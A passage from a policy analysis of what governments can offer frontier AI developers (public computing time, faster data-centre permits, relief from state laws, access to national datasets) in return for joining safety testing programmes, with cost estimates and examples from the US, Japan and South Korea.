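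When prices change this much, it matters whether a government grants hours or dollars. The B300 cost $4.55 an hour in late 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, The Business Times reported. A $110 million credit would have bought about 24 million hours at the first price and 14 million at the second, while a grant of hours would have risen in value. Government policy can also affect the price. By late November it had fallen 7%, after Washington tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips and Asian data centres began offering spare capacity to American buyers.

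A developer short of capacity may value an hour of computing well above its price. Anthropic's prospectus describes the company as "compute-constrained", with more customer demand than it can serve. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. If it moved research that uses $110 million of computing to a public machine and used the freed chips to serve customers, it would earn about $750 million in extra revenue at that average rate, more than the estimated $540 million cost of a 30-day delay.

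That figure is close to a ceiling because it holds only if new customers would pay as much as existing ones, Anthropic could move the research without losing any time, and the company has no spare chips. The evidence on spare chips is mixed. Sen reports that Anthropic declined to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200 chips from SpaceX, which then offered them to new tenants at around $5 an hour. Musk had said a week earlier that Anthropic would probably keep renting from SpaceX and might want far more. Anthropic may have preferred newer chips, but in that case a grant of time on an older public machine would also be worth less to it than the market price.

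Long contracts can also reduce how much a developer saves by using free public computing time. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade and would owe about 80% of it whether or not it used the capacity, according to a September Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Free hours don't reduce these fixed payments. They only add capacity, which is worth little unless computing is scarce.

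### How far a grant goes at a large developer

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. This was 55% of its revenue, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The spending averaged about $49 million a day, so the example grant would have covered a little over two days.

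OpenAI's spending on computing is harder to estimate because its published figures are projections that keep changing. In February 2026 it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a higher projection of $750 billion by 2030. A presentation from the same month projected $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). An analyst at the brokerage Bernstein added up the contracts OpenAI had disclosed, for a cumulative total of $614 billion by 2030 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). The analyst assumed that every data centre would open on schedule, which is unlikely.

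The table uses the lowest of these figures and spreads it evenly over five years, although actual spending will start lower and rise. Using one of the others would hardly change the comparison.

| Developer or contract | Computing cost | How long a $110 million grant would last |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up (hypothetical) | $10 million a year | 11 years |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion in six months | 2.2 days |
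| Anthropic's SpaceX contract, once SpaceX delivers all the capacity | $3.1 billion a month | 1.1 days |
| OpenAI, $600 billion over five years | $120 billion a year | 8 hours |

OpenAI could still use the money. It was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Cash burn counts only what a company spends beyond what it takes in, but even the whole grant would replace just 0.24% of it, approximately.

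Comparing a grant with a developer's total computing bill shows how noticeable it would be, but joining depends on whether the grant covers the cost of joining. The largest predictable part of that cost is delay. On the assumptions of the 30-day example, a developer with run rate *r* forgoes *r* × 0.10 ÷ 12, or *r*/120. A grant therefore covers the delay if

*V* ≥ *r*/120, which is the same as *r* ≤ 120 × *V*

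The full $110 million of computing time would offset the loss for a developer with a run rate of up to about $13 billion. If the developer can use only 47% of the hours, that limit falls to about $6 billion. A developer with a $5 billion run rate would forgo about $42 million, so it would come out ahead in both cases. A developer with a $65 billion run rate would recover at most a fifth of its loss.

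The grant is therefore worth less relative to the cost of joining for larger developers, even if an hour is worth the same to every developer. A government could offer more hours, but at $2.50 each, covering the $0.54 billion cost of delay would take about 25,000 accelerators for a year, or about 53,000 at the lower usable fraction. If the government could offer chips as valuable as the H200 in late 2026, 9,500 would be enough with full use. These figures exclude the other costs of joining.

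If the government's tests run entirely at the same time as the developer's own, they cause no delay, and even the reduced $51 million grant would exceed the $28 million estimate for Anthropic's staff time. So whether a modest grant can matter to a frontier developer depends more on how quickly the government tests than on how much computing it gives away.

### Public machines and private clusters

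The example grant of 5,000 accelerators for a year would take up 92% of Isambard-AI, the University of Bristol machine that was Britain's most powerful when it opened in July 2025. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 superchips, each combining a processor with an accelerator of the H100's generation. Giving one developer 5,000 of them would leave only 448 for the universities and small companies the government bought the machine for.

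Other governments have bigger machines. EuroHPC, the body that buys supercomputers for the European Union and its member states, paid half the cost of JUPITER, a German system that opened in September 2025. The US Energy Department runs several of the largest, and its Oak Ridge laboratory is adding two more, Discovery and Lux, for the Genesis Mission, according to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026).

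| System | Owner or funder | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | UK government | 5,448 |
| Leonardo, Bologna | EuroHPC and Italy | about 13,800 |
| JUPITER, Jülich | EuroHPC and Germany | about 24,000 |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | US Energy Department | about 37,900 |
| Aurora, Argonne | US Energy Department | about 63,700 |
| Cluster Anthropic leased from SpaceX | Private | about 50,000 |
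| Colossus, Memphis, in 2025 | xAI | about 200,000 |

Comparing chip counts makes the public machines look stronger than they are. Frontier's accelerators are AMD chips from 2021, and engineers chose them mainly for physical simulations, which need more precise arithmetic than AI does. Private developers also have several clusters each. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX will reach $3.1 billion a month, which at $10 per chip per hour would rent about 425,000 Blackwell chips around the clock, or 78 times the number of chips in Isambard-AI.

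No government can give a developer a whole machine, because thousands of scientists already depend on it. Germany and EuroHPC would have to give a leading developer all of JUPITER for a year to cover the cost of a 30-day delay at the assumed chip price. New public systems will narrow the gap somewhat. The Energy Department announced in October 2025 that Nvidia and Oracle would help it build Solstice, a system of 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne, and the EU plans "gigafactories" of around the same size. A tenth of such a machine, 10,000 chips, would be a substantial grant and would leave the rest for researchers.

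The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared pool of computing for American researchers. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 that matches academics with time on federal computers and credits from companies. The federal task force that designed NAIRR estimated in 2023 that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic spends that much on computing in less than two months, at its average rate for the first half of 2026.

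The pilot serves universities, non-profit organisations and small businesses that hold federal grants. Frontier developers aren't eligible for its free hours but contribute to it. The founding partners included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Governments could also reduce developers' costs directly by running safety tests on public machines, because companies would then have to supply less computing. Anthropic's promise to supply computing for government testers suggests that officials were short of it. Developers would have to trust the government with their model weights, but this is the only use of public computing as an incentive that has an obvious connection to the safety programme.

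### The Genesis Mission and the pledges from companies

In the Genesis Mission, developers supply much of the computing to the government. The executive order that launched it directed the Energy Department to build a platform on which scientists could use federal computers, AI models and research data. The platform was to include machines "capable of supporting large-scale model training". The order gave the Energy Secretary 90 days to identify the available computing and 270 days to try to demonstrate a first version.

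On paper, this could have become a source of public compute for developers. The department was to set up standard agreements with companies that had advanced AI or computing, including rules on who owns the resulting inventions. It was also to protect trade secrets and control access to data and machines. The order sets no safety conditions for the companies' own models, so a company could join without letting CAISI test anything.

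By December 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and 21 other companies had signed memoranda with the U.S. Department of Energy, set up projects with it or expressed interest, according to *Trump Administration's Genesis Mission Enlists 24 AI Companies for Scientific Research*. In February 2026, the department created a consortium to organise them, administered by a contractor, TechWerx. Its working groups cover data sharing, compliance, faster research, and model validation and reliability, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships*. The validation and reliability group is the closest the consortium has to a safety function, although it appears to be concerned with whether scientists can rely on a model's results.

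The sums grew over the summer. On 22 July, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from consortium members, including computing credits and access to models. The same day, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the government added more than $5 billion of its own and expanded the mission to more than 15 agencies.

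On 8 October, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. MeriTalk lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, and smaller amounts from six others, including Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft, Meta and xAI were not among the eleven.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together promised the government $500 million, more than four times the value of the example grant. At the assumed price, OpenAI's $200 million alone would rent about 9,100 accelerators for a year, more than Isambard-AI has. If a government offered OpenAI $110 million in computing credits to join a safety programme, the credits would be worth about half of what OpenAI had just promised.

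The pledges probably cost the companies less than the headline figures. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* points out that the White House gave no delivery period and did not explain how it calculated the values. If Anthropic is contributing access to its Claude models, valued at the usual price, the average serving cost of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue implies that $150 million of access would cost the company around $22 million. But while Anthropic is short of chips, it would also have to turn away some paying customers, which would bring the true cost closer to the full price.

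Companies also have commercial reasons to donate computing. Amazon will spread its $50 million over three years and apply the credits to agencies' existing contracts, so the scientists who use them will learn to work on Amazon's systems. Donating also introduces developers to the laboratories that choose partners. Research teams needed a private-sector partner to apply for the larger grants in a $293 million Genesis funding round (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*), and companies were the largest group in the 278 teams that won the first awards.

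OpenAI and Anthropic are buying computing as fast as they can get it. But a company that gives away $150 million or $200 million worth of computing for goodwill and contacts is unlikely to accept outside testing in return for a similar amount. The largest developers need capacity on a scale that depends on land and electricity, which governments control by means other than granting computing time.

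### Credits for smaller developers

The comparison reverses for a start-up with 50 employees and $50 million in annual revenue that receives 500 accelerators for a year. The grant is worth about $11 million at the assumed price, or $5 million at the lower usable fraction. Under the same assumptions, a 30-day delay to its next model would cost the start-up about $0.4 million. If the safety programme also took up five engineers for a month at $30,000 each, the total cost would be less than $0.6 million. The start-up would join even if it could use only a tenth of the hours.

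The formula overstates the value of credits to some small companies. A start-up that would never have rented $11 million of computing doesn't save $11 million by getting it free. The grant is worth what the company would have been willing to pay for the computing, which may be much less, although it could still let the company train a model it otherwise wouldn't.

Some public schemes offer little computing time. EuroHPC's programme for start-ups and small businesses has an entry-level grant of 5,000 GPU-hours, worth $12,500 at $2.50 an hour, and a second tier of up to 50,000, worth up to $125,000. Anthropic would use 50,000 GPU-hours in less than four minutes, but that may be enough for a small company adapting an existing model to a new language or to medical records.

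Larger European awards have come with a condition. In 2024, the European Commission and EuroHPC gave four start-ups 2 million hours of computing time each through the Large AI Grand Challenge. The winners had to either release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. This explicitly exchanged computing time for information, but the information was about how to build a model, and the winners could choose what to publish about its flaws.

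### Japan's GENIAC

Japan has run the longest series of such awards. Its economy ministry and the research funder NEDO started the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) in February 2024 to build up domestic developers. The first round supported 10 organisations for about six months, the second supported 20, and the third, which began in 2025, supported 24. Most recipients have been start-ups, with some universities and a few large companies such as Fujitsu.

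NEDO pays for computing that the recipients rent from commercial cloud companies, so the government doesn't need to own a supercomputer. The developers avoid shared queues and open-research rules, which puts *u* closer to 1 than on a public machine. The amounts are modest by frontier standards. Amazon, one of the suppliers, said it set up 127 servers with eight H100 chips each for its customers in the second round. Using about 1,000 chips for six months comes to 4.5 million chip-hours, or $11 million at the assumed price, shared by several developers.

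The scheme's stated purposes include sharing knowledge, as well as providing computing and help with data. The ministry brings recipients together to discuss training and introduces them to companies that might use their models. Many recipients have published what they built. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, trained a model with 100 billion parameters and described how it did so in a technical report. A University of Tokyo team released its model, Tanuki, under a licence that allows commercial use, and the start-up Stockmark did the same with a 100-billion-parameter model.

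GENIAC is therefore some evidence that developers will exchange technical knowledge when a government pays for their computing. This was easy for them partly because they all received the subsidy at once, so none had to go first, and many worked in different markets, such as speech, driving and drug discovery. What they learned from each other also mostly helped them train better models. Publishing a good model improves a company's reputation, but it may lose customers if it discloses a dangerous flaw. The scheme's core terms don't require recipients to submit models for outside safety testing or to report incidents, so it doesn't show whether they would accept those conditions too.

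Japan does pay for safety work separately. In 2025, NEDO launched a prize competition under the GENIAC name that included a category for finding and reducing the risks of generative AI. The prizes reward people who choose to look for problems, but they don't require every subsidised developer to report the problems it finds.

### South Korea's sovereign model competition

South Korea attached tougher conditions. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI, to build "sovereign" models, meaning ones that Korean companies develop themselves. The budget for chips, data and staff was about 530 billion won, or a little under $400 million. The teams were to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. The ministry planned to review them about every six months and remove teams until two were left.

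The largest companies needed the computing least. Naver and SK Telecom, which operate their own data centres, rented chips to the government for other teams to use. They competed for national champion status and the data and other support that came with it.

The ministry mainly required original work, performance and openness in return. Teams released their first models publicly around the end of December 2025. In the January 2026 review, benchmark tests counted for 40 points out of 100, expert judgement for 35 and user evaluations for 25. Safety was at most a minor part of the score. The AI Basic Act, a separate law that took effect the same month, put safety duties on developers of very large models, so the ministry may have seen no need to use the competition to promote safety.

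Open release led to disclosures that the ministry did not have to negotiate. At the start of January, the head of another Korean AI company claimed that Upstage had copied parts of its model from one by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Upstage held a public session the next day and showed critics its training records, and the accuser apologised. Other researchers found that Naver's model processed images with components from Alibaba's Qwen. Two weeks later, the ministry removed Naver for failing the originality requirement and NC AI for scoring too low.

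Upstage opened records that developers normally keep private within a day or two because its place in the competition was at risk. The ministry could make this threat because it handed out support in stages. A government that gives a developer a full year's computing upfront has much less leverage three months later. The same design could work with a safety condition. A developer would receive its next six months of chips only after outside testers had examined its current model and it had reported any serious incidents.

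The threat of losing public computing time was weaker for companies with their own. When the ministry opened a second chance for a new team to join, Naver and NC AI both declined to apply. Two start-ups applied, Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs, and Motif won the place. This is consistent with public computing time being worth less to companies that already have their own, although Naver may also have wanted to avoid another embarrassing review.

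Japan and South Korea could probably add outside testing to their schemes without losing many participants, since testing would cost a small fraction of what the developers receive. They would learn less about the most dangerous capabilities than the American and British institutes do, because the subsidised models are generally behind the frontier. But testing would still be useful because many of these models have open weights, which a developer cannot withdraw after publication if someone finds a serious flaw. The subsidies encourage developers to release these models, and government testing is most valuable before they do.

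## What do the largest developers want from government instead?

The largest developers have asked the American government for help with getting permits, connecting quickly to the electricity grid and gaining exemptions from state law. They can't buy these the way they can buy chips and construction work.

### What faster approval is worth

OpenAI treats electricity as a main limit on American AI. In October, Lehane (2025), its chief global affairs officer, told the White House science office that the United States had added 51 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and China 429. He wrote that critical equipment often took more than two years to arrive, and that one Midwestern transmission line had taken 13 years to build. OpenAI was itself planning almost seven gigawatts of data centres, so it had reason to present the shortage as urgent.

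Lehane asked regulators to connect large data centres before all the necessary grid upgrades were complete, as Texas does, if the sites could cut their power use when demand neared the grid's limits. He also wanted faster environmental reviews on federal land and faster permits under the clean air and water laws.

A campus the Energy Department plans at Paducah, Kentucky, shows how much computing a developer could gain from even one extra month of access. It will have more than 1.2 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*. If each accelerator and its share of the server needs 2 kilowatts, the campus could run 600,000 accelerators, three times as many as xAI's Colossus had in 2025. They would supply 438 million accelerator-hours a month, ten times what the example grant of public compute supplies in a year.

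At $2.50 an hour, a month of that capacity is worth about $1.1 billion. If 20% of that remains after the developer pays for chips, buildings and power, each month gained is worth about $0.22 billion, and opening two and a half months early would cover the $0.54 billion cost of a 30-day release delay. But the campus won't be complete until 2031 or 2032, and the developer bears the cost of testing now. With a five-year wait and a 10% discount rate, the campus would have to open about four months early to break even.

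The 2 kilowatts and the 20% are guesses, and the calculation assumes that one developer uses the whole campus. Even so, it suggests that getting approval a few months faster could be worth more to a frontier developer than any grant of computing time a government is likely to make. Developers that build more data centres would also benefit more, because they need more permits.

### The bargain in Executive Order 14141

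On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden tried to trade federal land and faster construction for safety commitments. His Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each that they could lease for frontier AI data centres, defined as those that could develop models roughly matching or surpassing the state of the art. It also directed agencies to aim to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025, and the Energy Department to find underused grid connections.

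Bidders would have to describe the training they planned and their security measures, including who could enter the site. Three of the lease terms in section 4(h) then dealt with the models:

- the company had to follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which covered model weights as well as equipment;
- owners and operators of frontier data centres had to sign a memorandum with the Commerce Department, through the institute that later became CAISI, to facilitate research and evaluations on the models' national-security and other significant risks;
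- owners and operators had to work with the government on recurring assessments of what models developed on the site meant for national security.

The evaluation term covered any model that a company developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site. A developer that trained a model in a private data centre and then used it to serve customers from federal land would have had to include it.

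In other ways the term was weak. It did not require testing before release or say what would happen if a test found a serious danger. It also bound whoever owned or operated the data centre, so a developer that only rented space there might not have signed anything, and its landlord could hardly have handed over the developer's models for testing.

The order's policy section gave two reasons for these terms. Powerful models would matter to national security, so the laboratories that built and stored them needed better protection, and the government needed to evaluate what future models could do. The security terms in particular suit a lease, because guarded server rooms and isolated networks are cheaper to plan before construction than to add afterwards.

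But Biden attached many other conditions to the same land. Companies had to obtain enough new clean electricity to match their use hour by hour, buy a share of American-made chips or plan to do so, and make plans to offer spare computing to start-ups. They also had to pay every cost, including market rent, so their main benefit was speed. The clean-power condition would probably have cost far more than a memorandum on testing, so a company could have rejected the whole package for reasons unrelated to safety.

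### The July 2025 replacement

Trump revoked the order after just over six months. Executive Order 14318 of 23 July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), kept the offer of federal land and faster permits but dropped the conditions on models.

| | Executive Order 14141 (January 2025) | Executive Order 14318 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits | For AI infrastructure on federal sites | For qualifying projects on federal or other land |
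| Money | Companies pay all costs, including market rent | Agencies may offer loans, grants and tax incentives |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched hourly | Gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment all qualify for support |
| Security of model weights | Lease requires federal standards | No term |
| Model evaluation | Memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | No term |

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by pointing to "pages of DEI and climate requirements" in Biden's order. That is a reason to remove the clean-power and labour terms, but the revocation also removed the evaluation and security terms. A government that wants a safety condition to outlast an election might do better to write it separately from climate and labour requirements.

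The new order also covers almost any site a frontier developer would build, since a data centre project qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand or if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. In the participation condition, *R* should count only what a developer gains by joining the safety programme. If every large project gets faster permits, developers outside the programme get them too, and *R* is zero however valuable the permits are.

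### Federal sites since then

After the revocation, the Department of Energy chose four sites and announced plans to invite companies to build on them, so it had not leased those sites on Biden's terms.

The projects have since moved at different speeds. In March 2026, the department announced a 10-gigawatt data centre at a former uranium plant in Ohio, with a consortium led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. On 20 July it chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the government once made material for nuclear weapons. The Paducah campus, which the investment firm Brookfield will develop, followed nine days later. In August, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department had declined the proposals it had solicited for Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

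Neither the companies nor the department have publicly described any AI safety condition on these projects. Rigzone reports that the Paducah partners promised to pay for their own power so that other customers' bills wouldn't rise. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* notes that the Savannah River lease depends on "safety and security reviews", but at a nuclear site these probably concern the land and nearby work. The leases could still include unannounced terms.

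Officials justified offering the land on industrial policy grounds. Energy Secretary Chris Wright wanted to "ensure the United States wins the A.I. race" (WTOP News, *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data*, 2026), and the Department of Energy promoted about 8,000 construction jobs in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). A department that wants the jobs and the data centre for their own sake will find it hard to threaten to take the site away from a developer.

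### Can a government still attach a condition?

Neither Brookfield nor Amentum builds frontier models, so a safety condition would have to apply to their tenants. The department could require Brookfield to admit only developers that let CAISI test their models. When the department announced the Paducah project, Brookfield was still discussing the space with possible customers, so it could probably have accepted such a term without breaking an existing contract. But five leading developers already have CAISI agreements, so the term would change little for them. Requiring tenants to meet a security standard for model weights would require more of them, and the building could still be designed to meet that standard because nobody has designed it in detail yet.

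Developers can also build elsewhere if federal land comes with demanding conditions. OpenAI had announced six sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin by October 2025, and it builds some of its own power supply. Federal sites therefore have to offer an advantage. The one at Paducah, Kentucky, has transmission lines, water, fibre and roads left over from the uranium plant, which the project's partners say will significantly shorten the work. A developer would accept a safety condition there only if the time saved was worth more to it than the burden of complying. The federal government can't guarantee all of that saving, because Kentucky's utility regulators must approve the power agreement.

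A government has most of its leverage before construction starts. Brookfield expects about 30% of Paducah's $100 billion, or $30 billion, to go on the buildings and power supply, which can't be moved elsewhere. Once a campus is running, closing it because a developer refused a test would also harm workers, suppliers and customers. Developers know this, so a threat to close it isn't credible.

Dividing a lease into stages would help, as stages did in South Korea's model competition. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) describes the Savannah River arrangement as a phased lease. If each phase releases more land, the government could make the next one depend on the tenant's testing record. It could also fine a tenant for breaking a security rule. Officials might actually use a fine because it is a much smaller penalty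 than eviction. Biden's order took this approach to computing hardware on military land, calling for regulations with penalties.

### Relief from state laws

Governments can offer legal relief without providing land or spending much money. In March 2025, Lehane (2025) proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would give the federal government information about frontier models and some access to them. In exchange, they would get relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. They would also receive classified intelligence about threats, protection for the information they shared and protection from some liability, including preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

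Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* called the request bold but unsurprising, because the administration had already called for a plan to remove burdens on the private sector. The government could therefore end up giving legal relief to everyone for its own reasons, as with permits. Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2025, but overriding state laws takes an act of Congress, as Lehane acknowledged in March.

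His October letter tied the relief more closely to testing by proposing that Congress preempt state laws on frontier model safety and security for companies that partnered with CAISI. A company outside the programme would still have to obey those laws, so the whole value of the relief would count towards *R*. At least part of that value would also rise with the size of the firm. A safety report costs roughly the same to write whether a company has a million users or a billion, but the company's exposure to lawsuits grows with the use of its models.

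However, the exchange would favour developers. The relief would be in a federal statute, but CAISI's first memoranda were not legally binding, so a developer could stop cooperating at any time. Congress could correct this by ending the relief for any company that withdrew from testing.

OpenAI changed its position in June 2026. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI be required to evaluate the most capable models before release, once it has the expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks after the federal system was in place. Companies would remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. Because testing would be compulsory, preemption would no longer be an incentive for individual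 companies to join, but it would give the industry a reason to support the federal law.

The blueprint also weakens OpenAI's 2025 argument, in which Lehane warned of a patchwork of conflicting state rules. It praises the laws of California, New York and Illinois for sharing common requirements, and Lehane (2026) repeated the point in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. If the laws already agree, preemption mainly saves a company the cost of duplicate reporting. It would save much more if it removed a state duty without a federal replacement, but the public would then lose a safeguard. So the more valuable the relief is to developers, the more carefully a government needs to check where the saving comes from.

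In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) sees a similar danger in the timing of preemption. Congress can override state laws in one vote, but CAISI would need years to develop tests for risks such as loss of control. If preemption came first, nothing would replace California's law, which is already in force with its own definitions and penalties, until those tests were ready. Khan also objects to the missed-deadline rule, which lets a model escape evaluation when CAISI is too busy, and suggests a limited extension instead.

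Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed testing, according to Khan. The two companies therefore disagree about how much power a federal tester should have. Just Security found more agreement in 2025, when it compared submissions to the White House from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many other organisations. The submissions shared the themes of energy and infrastructure, federal preemption and export controls, though the companies' specific requests may have differed.

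### Relief that makes safety work easier

Some of the legal changes that developers want would remove obstacles to safety work. *Lab Statements on AI Governance* (Wei, Moulange and colleagues) reports that Anthropic asked in 2023 for clarity about antitrust law, because rivals that coordinate on safety risk accusations of collusion. OpenAI's blueprint asks for similar legal certainty so that developers can share threat intelligence, test methods and lessons from incidents.

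In his October letter, Lehane also asked for a general authorisation for vetted staff who test models for chemical, biological or nuclear risks, because showing sensitive technical information to a foreign colleague can count as an export under export rules. He wanted immunity for companies that check, under approved protocols, whether their models would produce child sexual abuse material. He also recommended exempting sensitive technical data that companies voluntarily give CAISI from freedom of information requests.

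These changes would lower *C* and the trade-secrets part of *pL*, and would remove much less public protection than preemption would. The information exemption could still hide a serious finding from the public, so it would need limits. A government could encourage companies to join its safety programme by reserving the testing permissions for members. But that would make it harder for everyone else to test models for the most dangerous abilities, and CAISI doesn't see the models of developers outside the programme.

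## What is access to national datasets worth, and on what terms can it be given?

A government can give data to one company at a time, whereas land, permits and legal relief tend to go to a whole industry at once. Some government data also have no substitute. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, and no developer could lawfully repeat one. The National Health Service (NHS) holds the medical histories of almost everyone in England because it treats almost everyone, and a company cannot buy them.

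Data also differ from computing time in that several developers can use the same data at once. A ministry can't lend the same 5,000 accelerators to two developers at the same time, but it can give five developers access to the same records for little more than the cost of vetting the developers.

This affects who has a reason to join. Suppose five developers compete and a dataset is worth two things to each: *a*, a gain that it keeps whatever its rivals have, and *c*, an advantage over rivals that lack the data. If *m* of its four rivals have joined the programme, a member's payoff is

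*a* + *c* × (1 − *m*/4)

A developer that stays out loses *c* × *m*/4, because members take business from it. Joining is worth *a* + *c* more than staying out, whatever *m* is. If *a* is $20 million and *c* is $100 million, the first developer to join gains $120 million. The last ends up only $20 million ahead of where it started, but joining is also worth $120 million to it, because it would have lost $100 million by staying out. A fixed stock of computing time, by contrast, is worth less to each member as more developers join.

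The calculation assumes that the competitive effect grows in proportion to membership and that the government keeps the data from outsiders. If the government publishes the data, every developer gets the $20 million and joining adds nothing. Developers as a group should prefer publication, since they would receive the same data without conditions.

### What partners may do with Genesis Mission data

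In Executive Order 14363, Trump called federal scientific datasets the largest such collection in the world. In July 2026, the White House listed more than 150 petabytes from NASA's telescopes and spacecraft, veterans' health records and genomes, and decades of data from the nuclear weapons programme. It assigned these datasets to particular scientific problems and did not promise companies copies in return for joining.

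A company's rights depend on which agreement it has signed. Anthropic and xAI signed the December 2025 memoranda along with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the US Energy Department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) announces no data rights or safety condition. The developers want the data. Anthropic described its part in the mission as a multi-year partnership that could affect all 17 national laboratories, and it counted "decades of experimental data" among the assets America should combine with frontier AI.

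The Department of Energy has published detailed terms for the research teams that won money in its $293 million funding round. Its *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) includes a template for a data use agreement between a laboratory and an outside participant, which can be a company.

| Material | What the company may do with it |
|---|---|
| Data and models the laboratory already had | Use them for the project only, under a licence the laboratory can revoke |
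| Data and models the project produces | Use them for the project and for internal, non-commercial research |
| Project models, if the parties choose deployment by the company | Copy, adapt and distribute them in order to deploy them in the United States |
| Project models, if the parties choose deployment by the laboratory | Use and adapt them, but not distribute them |

Under these terms a developer could not add a laboratory's archive to the training data for its next general-purpose model, because that use falls outside the project. It could get closer to this by training its own model further on the laboratory's data. The template offers three ways to divide the resulting weights: the company owns them, both parties own them, or the laboratory owns the architecture and code while the company owns the weights. Even a company that owns the weights must comply with the licence on the data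 used to train them.

The government also restricts who else can see the results. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), which applies the same funding rules to a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, lets a company keep new data confidential for up to five years, after which the government can use and publish the data freely. For two years after the agreement ends, the company may not pass non-public results to a foreign-controlled firm without permission. The ban on transfers to firms tied to China, Russia and a few other countries has no time limit. Open-source release is exempt, so a company may publish results that it may not share privately with a Canadian partner. If the company breaks the transfer rules, the government can remove the confidentiality markings at no cost to itself.

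The template requires the parties to carry out a safety assessment and red-team tests, in which testers try to make the system cause harm, before anyone releases a model or dataset that could help with pathogen design, chemical weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. The parties must also keep training logs for safety audits and promptly report security incidents to each other. The reporting duty covers models "used" in the project as well as those it creates, so on a broad reading a company would have to tell the laboratory about a break-in that affected its own commercial model. It would not have to tell CAISI, which has no role under the template. The testing duty applies to what the parties release from the project, which will usually be a narrow scientific model.

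The department could therefore put a safety condition on frontier developers by copying a clause it has already written. It could require any company that uses laboratory data to tell both the laboratory and CAISI about serious incidents in the model it brings. LawAI, a legal research institute, sees the executive order as an opportunity to modernise oversight of research that could be used for good or harm, but notes that the order creates no new legal authority.

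Less data is ready to hand over than the announcements suggest. In *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security*, Grisham (2026), who co-leads the mission's data team, explained that each laboratory or programme controls its own data and decides who gets access. The unsolved problems Grisham listed include data use agreements with companies, the modernisation of "large troves" of old data, and the risk that an AI system can reveal something sensitive by combining several harmless records. AI agents also need their own access rules, since an agent can read far more files than a visiting scientist.

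Developers give up information too. According to Grisham, the platform could store every "thought" and response it generates, including the reasoning of AI agents. Developers usually guard their models' raw reasoning because rivals can train on it. A company would therefore want to know who can read those records before it connected its best model.

Finally, the department has begun to give away some of the value. In August 2026 it launched an initiative to build scientific models with open weights, which anyone can download (DOE's *U.S. Department of Energy Launches the Genesis Open Models Initiative* (2026)). The start-up Arcee is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1*, it will train in replicas of real research projects, including their partial results, logs and failures. Scientists rarely publish their failures, so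 developers can't collect such material from the web. Releasing the weights is good for science, but it reduces *c* because any developer can then use the model to generate training examples for its own models without joining a programme.

### How much does such data improve a model?

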